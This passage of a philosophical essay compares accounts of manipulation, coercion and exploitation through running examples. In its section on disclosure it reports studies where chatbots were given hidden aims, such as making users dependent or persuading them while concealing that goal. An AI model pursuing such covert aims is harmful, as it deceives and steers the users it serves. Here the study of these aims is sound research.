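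Renzo replies, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that Irving would still be imposing an end of his own, namely that she achieve hers. He would be treating her happiness as his end without treating her as a rational agent who is free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

The first half of this reply can't be enough, because a friend who sits up all night reasoning with Tonya also aims for her to achieve her ends, and he isn't manipulating her. The second half is stronger. Unlike the friend, Irving doesn't leave the decision to Tonya, which is a good reason to object to his lie even though she is better off for it.

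It is less convincing about Gorin's severely depressed patient, since her doctor's choice of words arguably helps carry out her own choice. Mildred has little ability to choose left to override, though Nathaniel does exploit what remains of it, her willingness to listen to her husband. Gorin can say that Nathaniel does nothing even pro tanto wrong. Renzo's argument, as the encyclopedia reports it, contains no such exception, and perhaps it shouldn't, since a loving son might well wish there had been another way.

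### Liars and careless people

These accounts usually agree with the trickery account, because people with false beliefs or misplaced fears tend to respond badly to their reasons. Iago is a manipulator on all of them. According to the encyclopedia, Noggle thinks his Mistake Account could be restated in terms of tracking reasons.

Noggle and Klenk disagree about people who don't want to lead anyone astray but don't care whether they do. If Irving has convinced himself that Tonya deserves the guilt, Noggle can't call his guilt trip manipulative, but Klenk can ask whether he would have used guilt without that belief. Klenk can also easily explain why Egon, who thinks other people's beliefs are ideal whenever they suit him, is manipulative, which is harder for Noggle. Marcia Baron's view is similar to Klenk's. She thinks manipulation may require only the aim of getting someone to do what one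 wants and recklessness about how one does it. Renzo is closer to Noggle because he requires the influencer to mislead intentionally.

The accounts divide differently over truthful threats. Irving's sincere threat to end the friendship was awkward for Noggle's 1996 account. It is awkward for Renzo's too, because it gives Tonya a new reason to stay. Renzo distinguishes misleading people about their reasons from changing their circumstances so that they have new ones, as an army does when it uses civilians as human shields. He doubts that these are the same kind of thing, and offers his account only for the first. Klenk counts the threat as manipulation because Irving uses whatever works, but the same reasoning risked counting the offer for the bicycle as manipulation too.

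Klenk's verdict doesn't depend on whether the influence is open. Suppose the shop assistant had told Tonya that he mentions the guarantee to everyone because it sells suitcases. He would be just as careless about her reasons, but she would know to check whether the guarantee was any good abroad.

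## Must manipulation be hidden?

If Tonya knows why the shop assistant mentions the guarantee, she can allow for his motive, as people do when they read a hotel's description of its own rooms. Some philosophers conclude from this that manipulation has to be hidden. On their view, an assistant who explains his sales technique isn't manipulating Tonya, however little he cares about her reasons.

### The hidden-influence account

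In 1981 the political theorist Alan Ware suggested an early version of the view that manipulation must be hidden. According to Noggle's summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ware thought that the target doesn't know or understand how the manipulator is influencing her. Alan Strudler wrote in 2005 that it is manipulation to change a person's behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". He didn't claim that this covers every case, which leaves room for manipulation that its targets notice.

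Susser and colleagues argued in 2019 that manipulation must be hidden. On their full definition, manipulators intentionally and covertly influence someone's decision-making by targeting and exploiting its weaknesses. By "covertly" they mean that she couldn't easily discover the influence even if she tried to work out what was affecting her. For example, a man who wants his partner to clean the house can manipulate her by lying that her mother is coming to visit, or by playing on her guilt without her noticing.

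This definition distinguishes manipulation from both persuasion and coercion. Someone who offers an argument wants the other person to follow it, and a robber wants his victim to see the gun, but a manipulator needs to keep something hidden. Susser and colleagues add that people who find out they were manipulated feel "played", which seems right about someone who learns that a friend's week of compliments was leading up to a request for a loan.

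The account also suits online settings. Companies can use detailed records of what people buy, read and post to find out when each person is easiest to influence, then change what that person sees and when. People also stop noticing tools they use every day, so a regular phone user notices her messages but hardly ever the layout of the screen. Susser and colleagues imagine a psychiatrist who advertises only to people he suspects of being depressed, at the times of day when he expects them to feel worst. They would object to this but not to a banner with a doctor's contact details on a health website, because readers can easily tell why it is there.

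### Hidden influence and autonomy

Susser and colleagues think an autonomous person must be able to deliberate, act on her conclusions, and endorse her reasons as her own if she reflects on them. Someone under a hidden influence may pursue a goal she didn't choose, or act on a reason she would reject if she saw it.

Susser and colleagues use this to explain what is wrong with manipulating people for their own good. Suppose a man has fought a bad habit all his life and one morning it is gone. He would be happy, but he might also be confused and suspicious because he couldn't explain the change. They think a kind manipulator does this sort of harm even when he brings his target closer to her own goals, though they allow that the benefit may outweigh it.

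They support this with T. M. Scanlon's remark that he wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even if a decorator would choose better. But Scanlon would presumably be just as annoyed if a decorator openly moved in a new sofa while he protested. He cares about who decides, and a person can take over someone else's decision without hiding anything.

### What has to be hidden?

Anyone can see the psychiatrist's advertisement and tell that he wants patients, but his readers don't know why it appeared at eleven at night. Most influences are partly visible and partly hidden, so it matters which part the account is about.

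In rare cases the influence itself is hidden, as in the popular idea of subliminal advertising. More often the target sees the influence but not how it works. Diners can see the salad at eye level without realising that its position affects what they take. Susser and colleagues call this placement plausibly manipulative, though perhaps justified. They say nutrition labels aren't manipulative, because the labels encourage people to slow down and think.

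The influencer can also hide his intention. Radim Belohrad holds that a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from his real ones. This fits Iago, since Othello hears what Iago tells him but doesn't know why he says it. It also fits many worries about chatbots. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues had 1,035 people in Britain and the United States talk to a chatbot about everyday problems. In some conditions the chatbot had an undisclosed aim, such as making the user more dependent on it. Someone who tells such a chatbot that he is lonely can read its whole reply without seeing the instructions behind it.

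Gregory Whitfield sets a weaker condition than Belohrad. In his view, manipulators use methods that obscure their intentions and make them deniable. If Irving sighs heavily whenever Tonya packs a box, she may be fairly sure what he is doing, but when she confronts him he can say that he slept badly. Whitfield's account helps explain why it can be hard to complain about manipulation even after noticing it.

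### Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teenager who nags her parents for a new phone. They know what she wants, what she is doing to get it, and why it is wearing them down, and she has no reason to deny any of it. Teenagers who press a friend to smoke are just as open. Guilt trips vary more, but their targets often know what the other person wants.

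Gorin gives a nastier example, in which two colleagues are competing for a promotion and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes how pleasant it is to be drunk, and makes no secret of why. On a bad day she gives in and loses the promotion as a result.

Susser and colleagues suspect that the open cases are mostly failed attempts to hide the manipulation. That may be true of many guilt trips, which tend to work better when the target thinks the guilt is her own idea, but it isn't true of the teenager. Jongepier and Klenk mention another defence, which distinguishes between kinds of awareness. Someone on a first date may know that her companion is charming her and still be too enthralled to use that knowledge. This describes charm well, and perhaps rage, but it doesn't describe the parents, who are tired and not enthralled.

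A defender of the view that manipulation must be hidden could also insist that people who call open pressure manipulation are speaking loosely. But she would have to say this about a lot of people, including Allen Wood, who finds it "more appalling than reassuring" that advertisers can manipulate us without deceiving us. Wood may be wrong about advertising, but he doesn't seem confused about what "manipulation" means.

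Klenk repeats a weaker counterexample from Krstić and Saville, in which Japanese propagandists in the Second World War promised good treatment to black American soldiers who deserted. The black soldiers knew that the promise was false, and the Japanese knew that they knew. The aim was to make white soldiers wonder whether their comrades would desert, and in the example the army withdraws the black units. Klenk counts this as manipulation without deception. But the plan relied on the white soldiers not knowing what the black soldiers thought of the offer, so its targets were missing something important.

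### Seeing through it

Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, whether it happens depends on the wrong person. Suppose his car salesman plays on a customer's pride and she notices. The requirement implies that the salesman hasn't manipulated her, but Klenk thinks that should depend on what the salesman did. He also thinks the requirement suggests that people who fail to notice manipulation are partly at fault, and that it encourages governments to educate the public when they should restrain the manipulators.

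These objections seem weaker than the open cases. A poisoner whose victim smells the poison hasn't killed anyone, but we don't conclude that people who fail to smell poison are to blame for their deaths, or that the remedy for poisoning is to teach people to detect it. Defenders of the account can say that the salesman tried to manipulate the customer and failed. Susser and colleagues say something close to this. They write that attempted covertness is central to manipulation, but that the attempt succeeds only if the target remains unaware.

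The customer who notices and buys the car anyway is a bigger problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk describes a similar case, in which Zaire, who works in online marketing, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows how the targeting works and what the advertisers want, and she tries to ignore the advertisements, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Perhaps they only reminded her of a question she had reason to reopen. But if they wore her down, the advertisers got what they wanted by the method they chose, and it would be odd to call that a failed attempt at manipulation.

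### Background music

Hidden influence can also be innocent. A dentist plays quiet music in her waiting room so that nervous patients will stay for their appointments. The patients hear the music, but most don't notice that it is calming them. They could find out by asking, but diners could find out about the salad by asking too. So if the cafeteria's influence is hidden, the dentist's seems to be too.

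Susser and colleagues think a manipulator must exploit a weakness in how people decide, as well as hide the influence. Whether the dentist is a manipulator on this account depends on what counts as a weakness. If any predictable response that bypasses reasoning counts, she exploits one. If only responses that tend to make people decide badly count, she doesn't, because it is fear of the drill that would make her patients decide badly. The narrower definition gives the better answer, but it separates the dentist from the psychiatrist by whether they exploit a weakness, not by whether they hide their influence.

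Hiding is still good evidence of manipulation when someone has to hide what he is doing because the other person would object to it. The dentist could put up a sign saying that she plays music to help people relax, and hardly anyone would mind. The psychiatrist could hardly say in his advertisement that he had chosen this hour because the reader was likely to be in despair, and Kant's borrower couldn't explain his plan either. But openness isn't good evidence of innocence, because the teenager can explain her method as often as she likes and still be manipulating.

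### Does disclosure work?

If manipulation had to be hidden, disclosing it would stop it. But Susser and colleagues think it isn't enough to tell people that they are targets. People would also need to know who is trying to manipulate them, how and why. Recent experiments with AI-written persuasion allow a rough test, because researchers can keep the message the same and change only what they disclose about it.

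Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested the effect of disclosing only a message's author. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but it changed the increase by about a tenth of a point compared with no label, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Calling the AI an "expert" may have made it more convincing, but the human-expert label made no significant difference either.

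Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, also disclosed the chatbot's purpose to some participants. In late July 2026 they had 1,500 British adults discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot presented as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot had instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal. A control group saw no notice. A second group saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, the kind of fact that EU law now requires chatbot providers to disclose. The remaining participants saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

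| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98 or 99 per cent said so afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also cite Boissin and colleagues (2025), who found that AI dialogues are about as persuasive when people think they are talking to a human. The instructions gave people new information, and those who read them argued back more and became more aware that someone was trying to persuade them. This is roughly what Susser and colleagues would predict. It also suggests that Belohrad was right to emphasise hidden intentions, since the chatbot's words were equally visible to everyone.

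The experiment doesn't show which part of the notice mattered, because one card gave the purpose, the method and the order to conceal the goal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose issues on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, and they warn that the effect may fade as people get used to such notices. A dishonest company could also write a misleading notice.

The people who still moved by 6.3 points are a harder case. On the hidden-influence account, the chatbot didn't manipulate them, since they knew its aim and its method. That may be true, because it was offering facts and evidence, and some of its arguments may have been good. But then some of the lost persuasion may have been legitimate too. Someone who has just read that a chatbot has been instructed to persuade her may reject sound arguments along with bad ones, so a smaller shift doesn't prove better judgment.

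The people who saw the instructions also rated the conversation as more manipulative, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale, although less was hidden from them than from anyone else. A defender of the view that manipulation must be hidden can reply that they were rating the attempt at concealment, which only they could see. That is fair, but it makes users' complaints a poor guide to how much manipulation occurs, since people complain most when they have discovered it.

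Telling users a chatbot's aim might be more useful to them than listing its tactics. Shen and colleagues ran four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion on the conversations in their study. The manipulative strategies these methods detected didn't correlate with how far people's beliefs moved. They also cite Sabour and colleagues (2025), who found that a hidden aim alone steered people towards harmful choices nearly as well as explicit psychological strategies did.

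Manipulation often works better when it is hidden, because people who don't know what someone is after have less reason to check what he tells them or to argue back. But hiding doesn't seem to be what makes an influence manipulative. Disclosure can weaken methods that rely on ignorance, but it does little against those that rely on fatigue, guilt or the fear of losing a friend. If the teenager announced that she would ask for the phone every hour until she got it, her parents would know what she was doing, but her requests could still wear them down.

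## How does manipulation differ from coercion and exploitation?

The teenager who asks for a phone every hour isn't deceiving her parents, and her only threat is to keep asking. If open pressure like this can be manipulation, we need to distinguish it from coercion, which also works by pressure. Exploitation is easy to confuse with both, because people say manipulators "exploit" their targets.

A loan illustrates the differences. Rosa delivers parcels, and her van has broken down. She needs 2,000 euros to repair it and loses 750 euros each week she can't work. A credit union would lend her the money for a year at 10 per cent but takes two weeks to decide. Owen, a private lender, charges 20 per cent and can lend it today. He shows her that his loan will cost 200 euros more in interest, but waiting would cost her 1,500 euros in lost work. She checks this with the credit union and signs Owen's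 contract. Owen has used rational persuasion, even though his only motive was profit.

He could get Rosa's signature in other ways. He could manipulate her by quoting a low monthly payment and changing the subject whenever she asks about the total. He could coerce her by threatening to burn the van. Or he could tell her the truth, threaten nothing and charge 60 per cent interest. That loan would cost her 1,000 euros more than the credit union's, which is still less than she would lose by waiting. It would be sensible for her to sign, and many people would say he had exploited her.

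### Changing the options or changing the decision

Joseph Raz argues that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation corrupts how she decides. This distinction fits Owen's simplest tactics. His threat to the van is coercive because Rosa can no longer refuse the loan and keep the van. Hiding the total is manipulative because her options are unchanged but she misjudges one of them.

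Changing someone's options isn't enough for coercion, since Owen also changes Rosa's options if he cuts his rate to 15 per cent. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* defines it more narrowly as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions.

Some threats still cause trouble for Raz's contrast. Suppose Owen and Rosa are old friends, and her cousin has offered to lend her the money immediately at 10 per cent. Owen says that if she borrows from the cousin, he will never speak to her again. Emotional blackmail is a standard example of manipulation, but it changes what the target can choose, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out about Irving and Tonya. Rosa can no longer take her cousin's loan and keep Owen's friendship. Raz's contrast therefore puts this threat in the same category as Owen's threat to burn the van, though most people would hesitate to call this one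 coercion.

### Pressure that falls short of coercion

Manipulation may differ from coercion only in how much pressure it exerts. On the pressure account, rational persuasion exerts no pressure, coercion exerts the most, and manipulation comes in between. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early version of this account in 1986, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. They describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he should take it, but he takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Because he could refuse, though it would be awkward, Faden, Beauchamp and King count this in-between case as manipulation.

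Joel Feinberg's scale of force has more steps, running from compulsion, as when Owen drags Rosa's hand across the paper, through coercion to manipulation, persuasion, enticement and simple requests. Feinberg separates coercion proper from coercive pressure, which seems to fit a threat that Rosa could defy despite the harm, such as a threat to scratch the van. He draws the line between forcing people to act and merely getting them to act somewhere in the range of manipulation and persuasion, so on his view some manipulation may force people.

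Trickery does not fit well on a scale of force. Rosa feels no pressure when Owen hides the total, yet this is a clearer case of manipulation than the doctor's displeasure. Sapir Handelman addressed this by adding more scales, one running from rational persuasion to outright lying and another measuring how much control the influencer has.

Even if we consider only pressure, we need to know where manipulation ends and coercion begins. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver proposed in 1992 that coercion involves incentives so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist them. The threat to burn Rosa's van meets this condition because she depends on it for her living, but the threat to scratch it doesn't. The threat to end the friendship doesn't either, because a sensible person might or might not give in.

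Their test works only if it is limited to threats. An interest-free loan is also an incentive that no rational person in Rosa's position could be expected to resist, but Owen wouldn't coerce her by offering one.

Kligman and Culver count pressure weaker than coercion as manipulation only if the influencer is no longer mainly trying to convince the other person in good faith and is deliberately pressing on what he takes to be the manipulable parts of her motivation. This condition is useful because much mild pressure is innocent. A credit union that charges 20 euros for a late payment puts pressure on its borrowers, but it isn't targeting a weakness in anyone's character.

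### Weakness of will

In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, Noggle (2020) looks for what manipulative pressure and trickery have in common. He argues that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically. Akrasia, or weakness of will, is acting against what one thinks, at the time, one has most reason to do, such as ordering another drink while thinking that one ought to go home. Noggle counts this as a mistake, so his Mistake Account covers pressure as well as trickery.

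Noggle's account fits some cases of pressure very well. Suppose Owen keeps Rosa in his office for three hours, going over the same points again and again. She has decided to sleep on it and still thinks she should, but she is exhausted and signs so that she can leave. Noggle can say that Owen got her to make a mistake even though he told her nothing false.

It fits the emotional blackmail less well. Rosa thinks about Owen's threat, decides that twenty years of friendship are worth more than the 200 euros she would save with her cousin, and signs. She is doing what she thinks best, and she may be right. If Noggle is correct, this isn't manipulative pressure, and by Kligman and Culver's test it isn't coercion either.

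A defender of Noggle could reply that Rosa has made a mistake, since a man who would end a friendship over a loan isn't much of a friend. But that mistake would be a false belief about Owen, not weakness of will, and she may know exactly what he is like and want to keep him as a friend anyway. The defender could instead deny that Owen manipulates her and call the threat a hard bargain. This is consistent, but it makes the verdict depend oddly on the price. If the difference were 2,000 euros, Rosa might think the friendship wasn't worth that much and still give in. Owen's threat would count as manipulation only in that case, though his words and his reason would be the same in both.

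Noggle's account also requires weakness of will to be a mistake. *Multiplicity self narrative and akrasia* (2014) argues that akratic (weak-willed) actions are often irrational, but not necessarily so. Suppose Rosa believes, out of pride, that she should never borrow money, and Owen nags her into taking a cheap loan that she badly needs. She acts against her own judgment, but that judgment was poor, and it is hard to say that taking the loan was a mistake. She could still reasonably object to the nagging.

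### Unfair power over someone's choice

Patricia Greenspan offers a way to explain why Rosa can complain even if she chooses well. Greenspan thinks manipulation partly resembles both coercion and deception without fitting squarely into either. One of her examples is Mark Twain's Tom Sawyer, who pretends to enjoy whitewashing a fence until his friends pay him to let them do it. Tom misleads them about his enthusiasm. He also arranges things so that they will feel envious or frustrated if they don't join in, which Greenspan compares to a threat.

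The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests reading Greenspan's view as a theory that manipulation contains elements of both pressure and deception. It objects that some peer pressure involves no deception and some misdirection involves no pressure. These cases would refute such a theory, but Greenspan says she isn't trying to spell out the conditions of manipulation, and she gives cases without deception herself. In some of them, the manipulator leaves someone with no good way out. For example, Owen might announce at Rosa's mother's birthday party that he is going to lend Rosa the money, and let the whole family thank him. Rosa knows his terms and can see what he is doing, but if she refuses now, she will look ungrateful.

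Greenspan thinks that when manipulation is wrong, it is because the manipulator takes more than his fair share of power over the other person's choice. We normally let other people's reactions affect what we do, and we could hardly get along with them otherwise. Someone who stages or threatens a reaction to get his way abuses this openness. She compares this unfairness to price-fixing. On her view, Rosa can object to Owen's emotional blackmail however well she weighed the friendship against the money, because he shouldn't have made her weigh them.

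The best explanation of what is wrong with emotional blackmail seems to be that the blackmailer takes too much power over the victim's choice. But this doesn't distinguish manipulation from other wrongs, because people can take too much power over someone's choice without manipulating them. For example, a landlord may do this by doubling a tenant's rent to make her leave.

### Manipulating the situation

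People can also manipulate someone without affecting her judgment at all. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, discusses an example from Joel Rudinow. A man named Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him after a fight with his wife. The admitting officer refuses because the clinic is overburdened. Smith tells her that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that she will have to admit him. Half an hour later he returns with the police, who believe they have talked him down and suggest keeping him overnight for observation, and the clinic admits him.

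Smith tricked the police, but he can't have tricked the admitting officer, since he had told her his plan. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, hospital rules require her to admit anyone the police bring in as suicidal, so he manipulated her by using the rules rather than by influencing her mind. The case fits poorly with Rudinow's own definition. Rudinow first wrote that manipulators deceive, apply pressure or play on a supposed weakness. He then dropped pressure from the list because he thought it was manipulative only when aimed at a weakness that would make the target unable to resist. The officer has no such weakness, unless having to follow rules counts as one.

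Noggle calls what Smith does to the police psychological manipulation and what he does to the officer situational manipulation. He also distinguishes situational manipulation that changes someone's decision from tactics that make the decision irrelevant. For example, a party that redraws electoral districts in its own favour can win without changing anyone's vote.

Owen could use the rules against Rosa. Suppose the parcel firm's rules say it can drop any driver who is off the road for more than a week, but her manager usually ignores this rule. Owen quietly gets head office to enforce it. Rosa now needs the money within days, so she signs. Her belief that she needs it is true, her worry is appropriate, and she isn't acting against her better judgment.

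Claudia Mills prefers to keep the word "manipulation" for tampering with what goes on inside a person. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such tampering is hard to distinguish from changing the person's situation. Emotional blackmail changes the target's situation, yet it seems to interfere with her mind at least as directly as Iago's planting of the handkerchief, which is meant to deceive Othello but works by moving an object.

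Renzo's distinction between misleading people about their reasons and giving them new ones may better separate psychological from situational manipulation. On this view, planting the handkerchief is psychological, while the deadline and Owen's sincere threat to end the friendship are both situational, even though the threat works on Rosa's feelings. Accounts based on mistakes or faulty mental states would then explain only the psychological kind, and the situational kind would need an account more like Greenspan's.

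### Coercion without a coercer

According to Harrison's review, Allen Wood holds in his 2014 chapter "Coercion, Manipulation, Exploitation" that people act under coercion if they don't choose what they do, or choose it only because they have no acceptable alternative. Rosa would therefore be coerced when head office enforces the rule, since she has no acceptable alternative to signing. Manipulation is subtler, and makes alternatives less attractive without removing them.

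Wood defines coercion and manipulation by what happens to the victim, so either can occur without anyone coercing or manipulating them. If a storm wrecks Rosa's van and she can't wait for the credit union, then by Wood's definition she borrows from Owen under coercion, even though he only offered her a loan.

Marcia Baron objects that people would naturally call this force rather than coercion. Harrison adds that a barking dog may drive someone across the road as effectively as a person's threats, but only the person wrongs her and takes away some of her dignity. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* similarly argues that a theory of coercion should attend to the coercer and the power behind his threats.

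These critics can find some support in Wood's own ideas. In another review of the collection, Moore (2016) reports that Wood thinks manipulation compromises people's freedom, which he understands as their independence from the will of others. A storm can limit what Rosa can do, but it has no will for her to depend on. So it matters a good deal to her whether Owen caused her trouble or found her already in it.

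### Taking unfair advantage

Even if Owen only found Rosa in trouble, he can still exploit her, which usually means taking unfair advantage of her situation. He charges 60 per cent because she can't wait two weeks. He doesn't need to influence how she thinks, since the more carefully she does the sums, the more certain she is to sign.

Someone can exploit a psychological weakness without offering unfair terms. Suppose Rosa panics at the sight of numbers, and Owen covers the table with spreadsheets until she signs just to make it stop. He may be charging a fair 10 per cent. Rosa can object that he exploited her panic to get a signature, but not that the terms took unfair advantage of her.

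Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, defines exploiting a person as making use of her or her capacities by taking advantage of a vulnerability. The vulnerability can lie in her circumstances, such as a broken van, or in her psychology, such as a fear of spreadsheets, so many manipulators are also exploiters. The definition doesn't mention unfairness, because Wood denies that exploitation is wrong by definition. He thinks we regard it as typically wrong because we find it shameful to treat people this way and degrading to be treated so.

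In 2014 Wood argued for handling "coercion" and "manipulation" in the same way. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that moral argument should identify objective facts that give us good reasons to condemn something, not just invoke our feelings or intuitions. If Rosa's cousin calls Owen's 60 per cent loan exploitative, meaning that Owen is making use of Rosa's breakdown, Owen has to admit that he is. The two can then argue about whether it is wrong.

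The same goes for coercion. A credit union that threatens to take Rosa's van if she stops repaying is using the threat to control what she does. On Wood's approach, we can call this coercive and still think it justified. Zwolinski, writing about whether markets are coercive, also argues for a definition that isn't moralized and leaves moral questions for a later step.

Wood's definition of exploitation seems too broad. A plumber who charges her ordinary rate to fix a burst pipe is making use of a vulnerability too, but hardly anyone would complain that she exploits her customers. The encyclopedia suggests a way round this problem. It notes that Wood's argument counts only against definitions that contain "wrongful" or a similar term, so a definition can still mention a feature that we have independent reason to dislike. For loans, that feature could be the gap between what Owen charges Rosa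 and what he would charge her if she could afford to wait. Owen and the cousin could agree on the size of this gap while disagreeing about whether it is wrong.

People sometimes benefit from exploitation. If a law capped interest rates and Owen stopped lending, Rosa would save 1,000 euros in interest but lose 1,500 euros in wages. In *Towards a New Theory of Exploitation*, Gray (2014) defends his theory against the objection that it would prevent deals that help people in need. The objection deserves an answer, but it doesn't show that Owen's terms are fair, because he could give Rosa the same help at 20 per cent interest and still make a profit.

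### Mixed cases and blurred lines

Owen can combine these methods. At 90 per cent, his loan would cost Rosa 1,600 euros more than the credit union's, so she would do better to wait. If he falsely tells her that the credit union has stopped lending and then charges her 90 per cent, he uses manipulation to create the vulnerability he exploits.

The lender can also overcharge Rosa openly and present the loan as a favour to an old friend. Greenspan describes a boss who similarly presents every unpleasant task as a kindness, because he could have assigned a worse one. His employees have to treat him as a benefactor, which makes it hard to question what they are getting. Rosa likewise can't haggle over 60 per cent without seeming ungrateful.

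A bluff combines coercion with deception. Suppose Owen threatens to burn the van but would never do it. His threat changes Rosa's beliefs about her options but not the options themselves, so by Raz's contrast it would be manipulation. But we wouldn't say that a robber with a toy gun is merely manipulating his victims, so coercion seems to require only that the victim believes the threat.

Exploitation concerns what Rosa gives up compared with what she gets, while persuasion, manipulation and coercion are ways of getting her to agree. Exploitation therefore doesn't belong on a scale with the other three, and there is no point on such a scale where manipulation becomes exploitation. A lender can do either, both or neither.

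Some of the other distinctions are fairly sharp. If Owen drags Rosa's hand across the paper, she hasn't chosen anything. If he tells her that the credit union has closed, he either believes it or he doesn't. There is usually also a definite answer to whether he has threatened to make her worse off for refusing, though a lender can try to blur this with a veiled threat, such as remarking that vans sometimes catch fire.

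Threats become coercive by degrees. Owen could threaten to let down one of Rosa's tyres, let down all four, or slash them, and any exact point at which coercion begins would be arbitrary. Persuasion also shades gradually into manipulative pressure. If Owen mentions once that he has spent all afternoon on Rosa's paperwork, he may only be explaining why he would like an answer today, but by the sixth time he is telling her nothing new and only adding pressure.

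## Can manipulation be defined at all, and is it wrong in itself?

Manipulation can have a blurred boundary, like the one Owen crosses somewhere between his first and sixth reminders about the paperwork, and still be definable. Nobody can say exactly how many centimetres make a person tall, but everyone agrees that being tall is a matter of height. Some philosophers doubt that manipulation depends on any single feature in the way that being tall depends on height. They think Owen's reminders, Iago's hints and a guilt trip can all be manipulation without sharing any one feature that makes them so.

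### Manipulation as a cluster

Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that the term "manipulation" has "combinatorial vagueness". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she connected manipulation with features such as deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, unethicalness and playing on non-rational impulses, but held that none of them is necessary or sufficient for it. For example, Iago is shrewd and deceptive, while a teenager who asks for a phone every hour is neither but does exert pressure.

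Shlomo Cohen offers a fuller theory of this kind in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* (2025). He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, which means that an act counts as manipulation if it resembles clear examples closely enough. "Sport" is probably another cluster concept. Darts takes little exertion and mountaineering has no opposing team, but both resemble football enough to count as sports.

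A metaphor unites the features in Cohen's cluster. He thinks that to see an influence as manipulation is to see it as operating a person like a mechanism, which he calls "mechanification". The metaphor fits better the more an influence has these features: the influencer intends to influence someone in this way, gets into her head, exploits her psychological vulnerabilities and isn't open about it, and the influence has effects the person influenced doesn't want and differs from what people would expect in the situation. Many of these features come in degrees, so there is no clear boundary between manipulation and other influence.

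Cohen's theory deals well with cases that were problems for the view that manipulation must be hidden. The teenager nags openly, but her nagging exploits her parents' tiredness and has an effect they don't want. The dentist's patients may not notice that the music is calming them, but they are glad to be calm and expect music in a waiting room.

Including people's expectations is awkward, though. In a family where everyone uses guilt trips, people expect them, so a guilt trip should count as less manipulative there than the same words would elsewhere. Yet someone who grew up in such a family might say that her relatives were unusually manipulative. Cohen could reply that the other features outweigh this one, but then we need to know how much each of them counts.

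The missing weights would cause more trouble than the fuzzy boundary for anyone who has to decide what counts as manipulation. Two people could agree about every feature of an advertisement but disagree about whether it is manipulative, and have no way to settle it. A regulator could set a threshold, but would have to justify it by something other than the concept of manipulation, such as the harm that advertisements above it tend to do.

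### How strong is the case against definitions?

Cohen's case rests largely on the failures of existing definitions. Gorin's reason-tracking definition counts some good advice as manipulation, and in *An Elusive Concept* (2025), Cohen tests it with two versions of a story. David hopes to see Dina's friend at a party and expects the friend to come if Dina does. In one version, Dina asks him whether she should go, and he truthfully tells her about people there who could help her career. In the other, Dina is attracted to David, and he approaches her with the same information, knowing that she may read something more into it.

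Cohen thinks David manipulates Dina only when he approaches her. We can't tell from Gorin's definition that it matters who started the conversation or how Dina feels about David. Cohen concludes that we need a sense of what manipulation is before we can apply the definition properly.

The story does show that Gorin's definition leaves something out. But the story may support the trickery account, which can explain the difference because David expects Dina to form a false belief about his interest in her and does nothing to prevent it.

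In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, Cohen also argues more broadly that reasoned argument and other kinds of influence are too entangled for us to define manipulation by contrasting them. For example, "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order, a plea or a sneer, depending on the tone. Listeners don't assess the tone as a reason, but they can't understand the sentence without it. This is a strong objection to counting every non-rational influence as manipulation, but a much weaker one to accounts like Noggle's or Renzo's, on which tone can help people respond well.

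The lack of a generally accepted definition so far is also unsurprising. Cohen himself notes that philosophers began publishing papers on the meaning of manipulation only in the 1970s, and that few did so before the 2000s.

### Is most manipulation harmless?

Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad. He thinks it seems bad because we think of the most extreme examples, so he describes an ordinary morning instead. You have set your alarm clock ten minutes fast to make yourself hurry. You tell your small daughter that she is truly grown up if she can dress faster than you. You send an easily offended colleague a slightly overdramatic account of why you are late, and you give your grumpy landlord a big smile on the stairs. Cohen thinks such influences ease social life so much that manipulation can't be bad at its core. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, he also rejects the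 Kantian claim that manipulation necessarily shows disrespect.

Whether the morning supports his conclusion depends on how many of its examples are manipulation. When Cohen criticises the bypass account, he says that smiling at a clerk or dressing smartly for an interview is normally not manipulative. Yet his ordinary morning includes the smile for the landlord and clothes chosen to impress possible collaborators. His theory lets him place these cases in the grey area. But most manipulation is harmless only if grey cases count as manipulation, and the harmless share is much smaller without them. The exaggerated message is a better example, because it is plainly misleading and many people would send it.

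The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people usually call an influence "manipulation" partly to criticise it, which a neutral definition doesn't capture. It adds that even if Cohen is right, we still have to explain what is wrong with the bad cases.

### Judging the influence without the word

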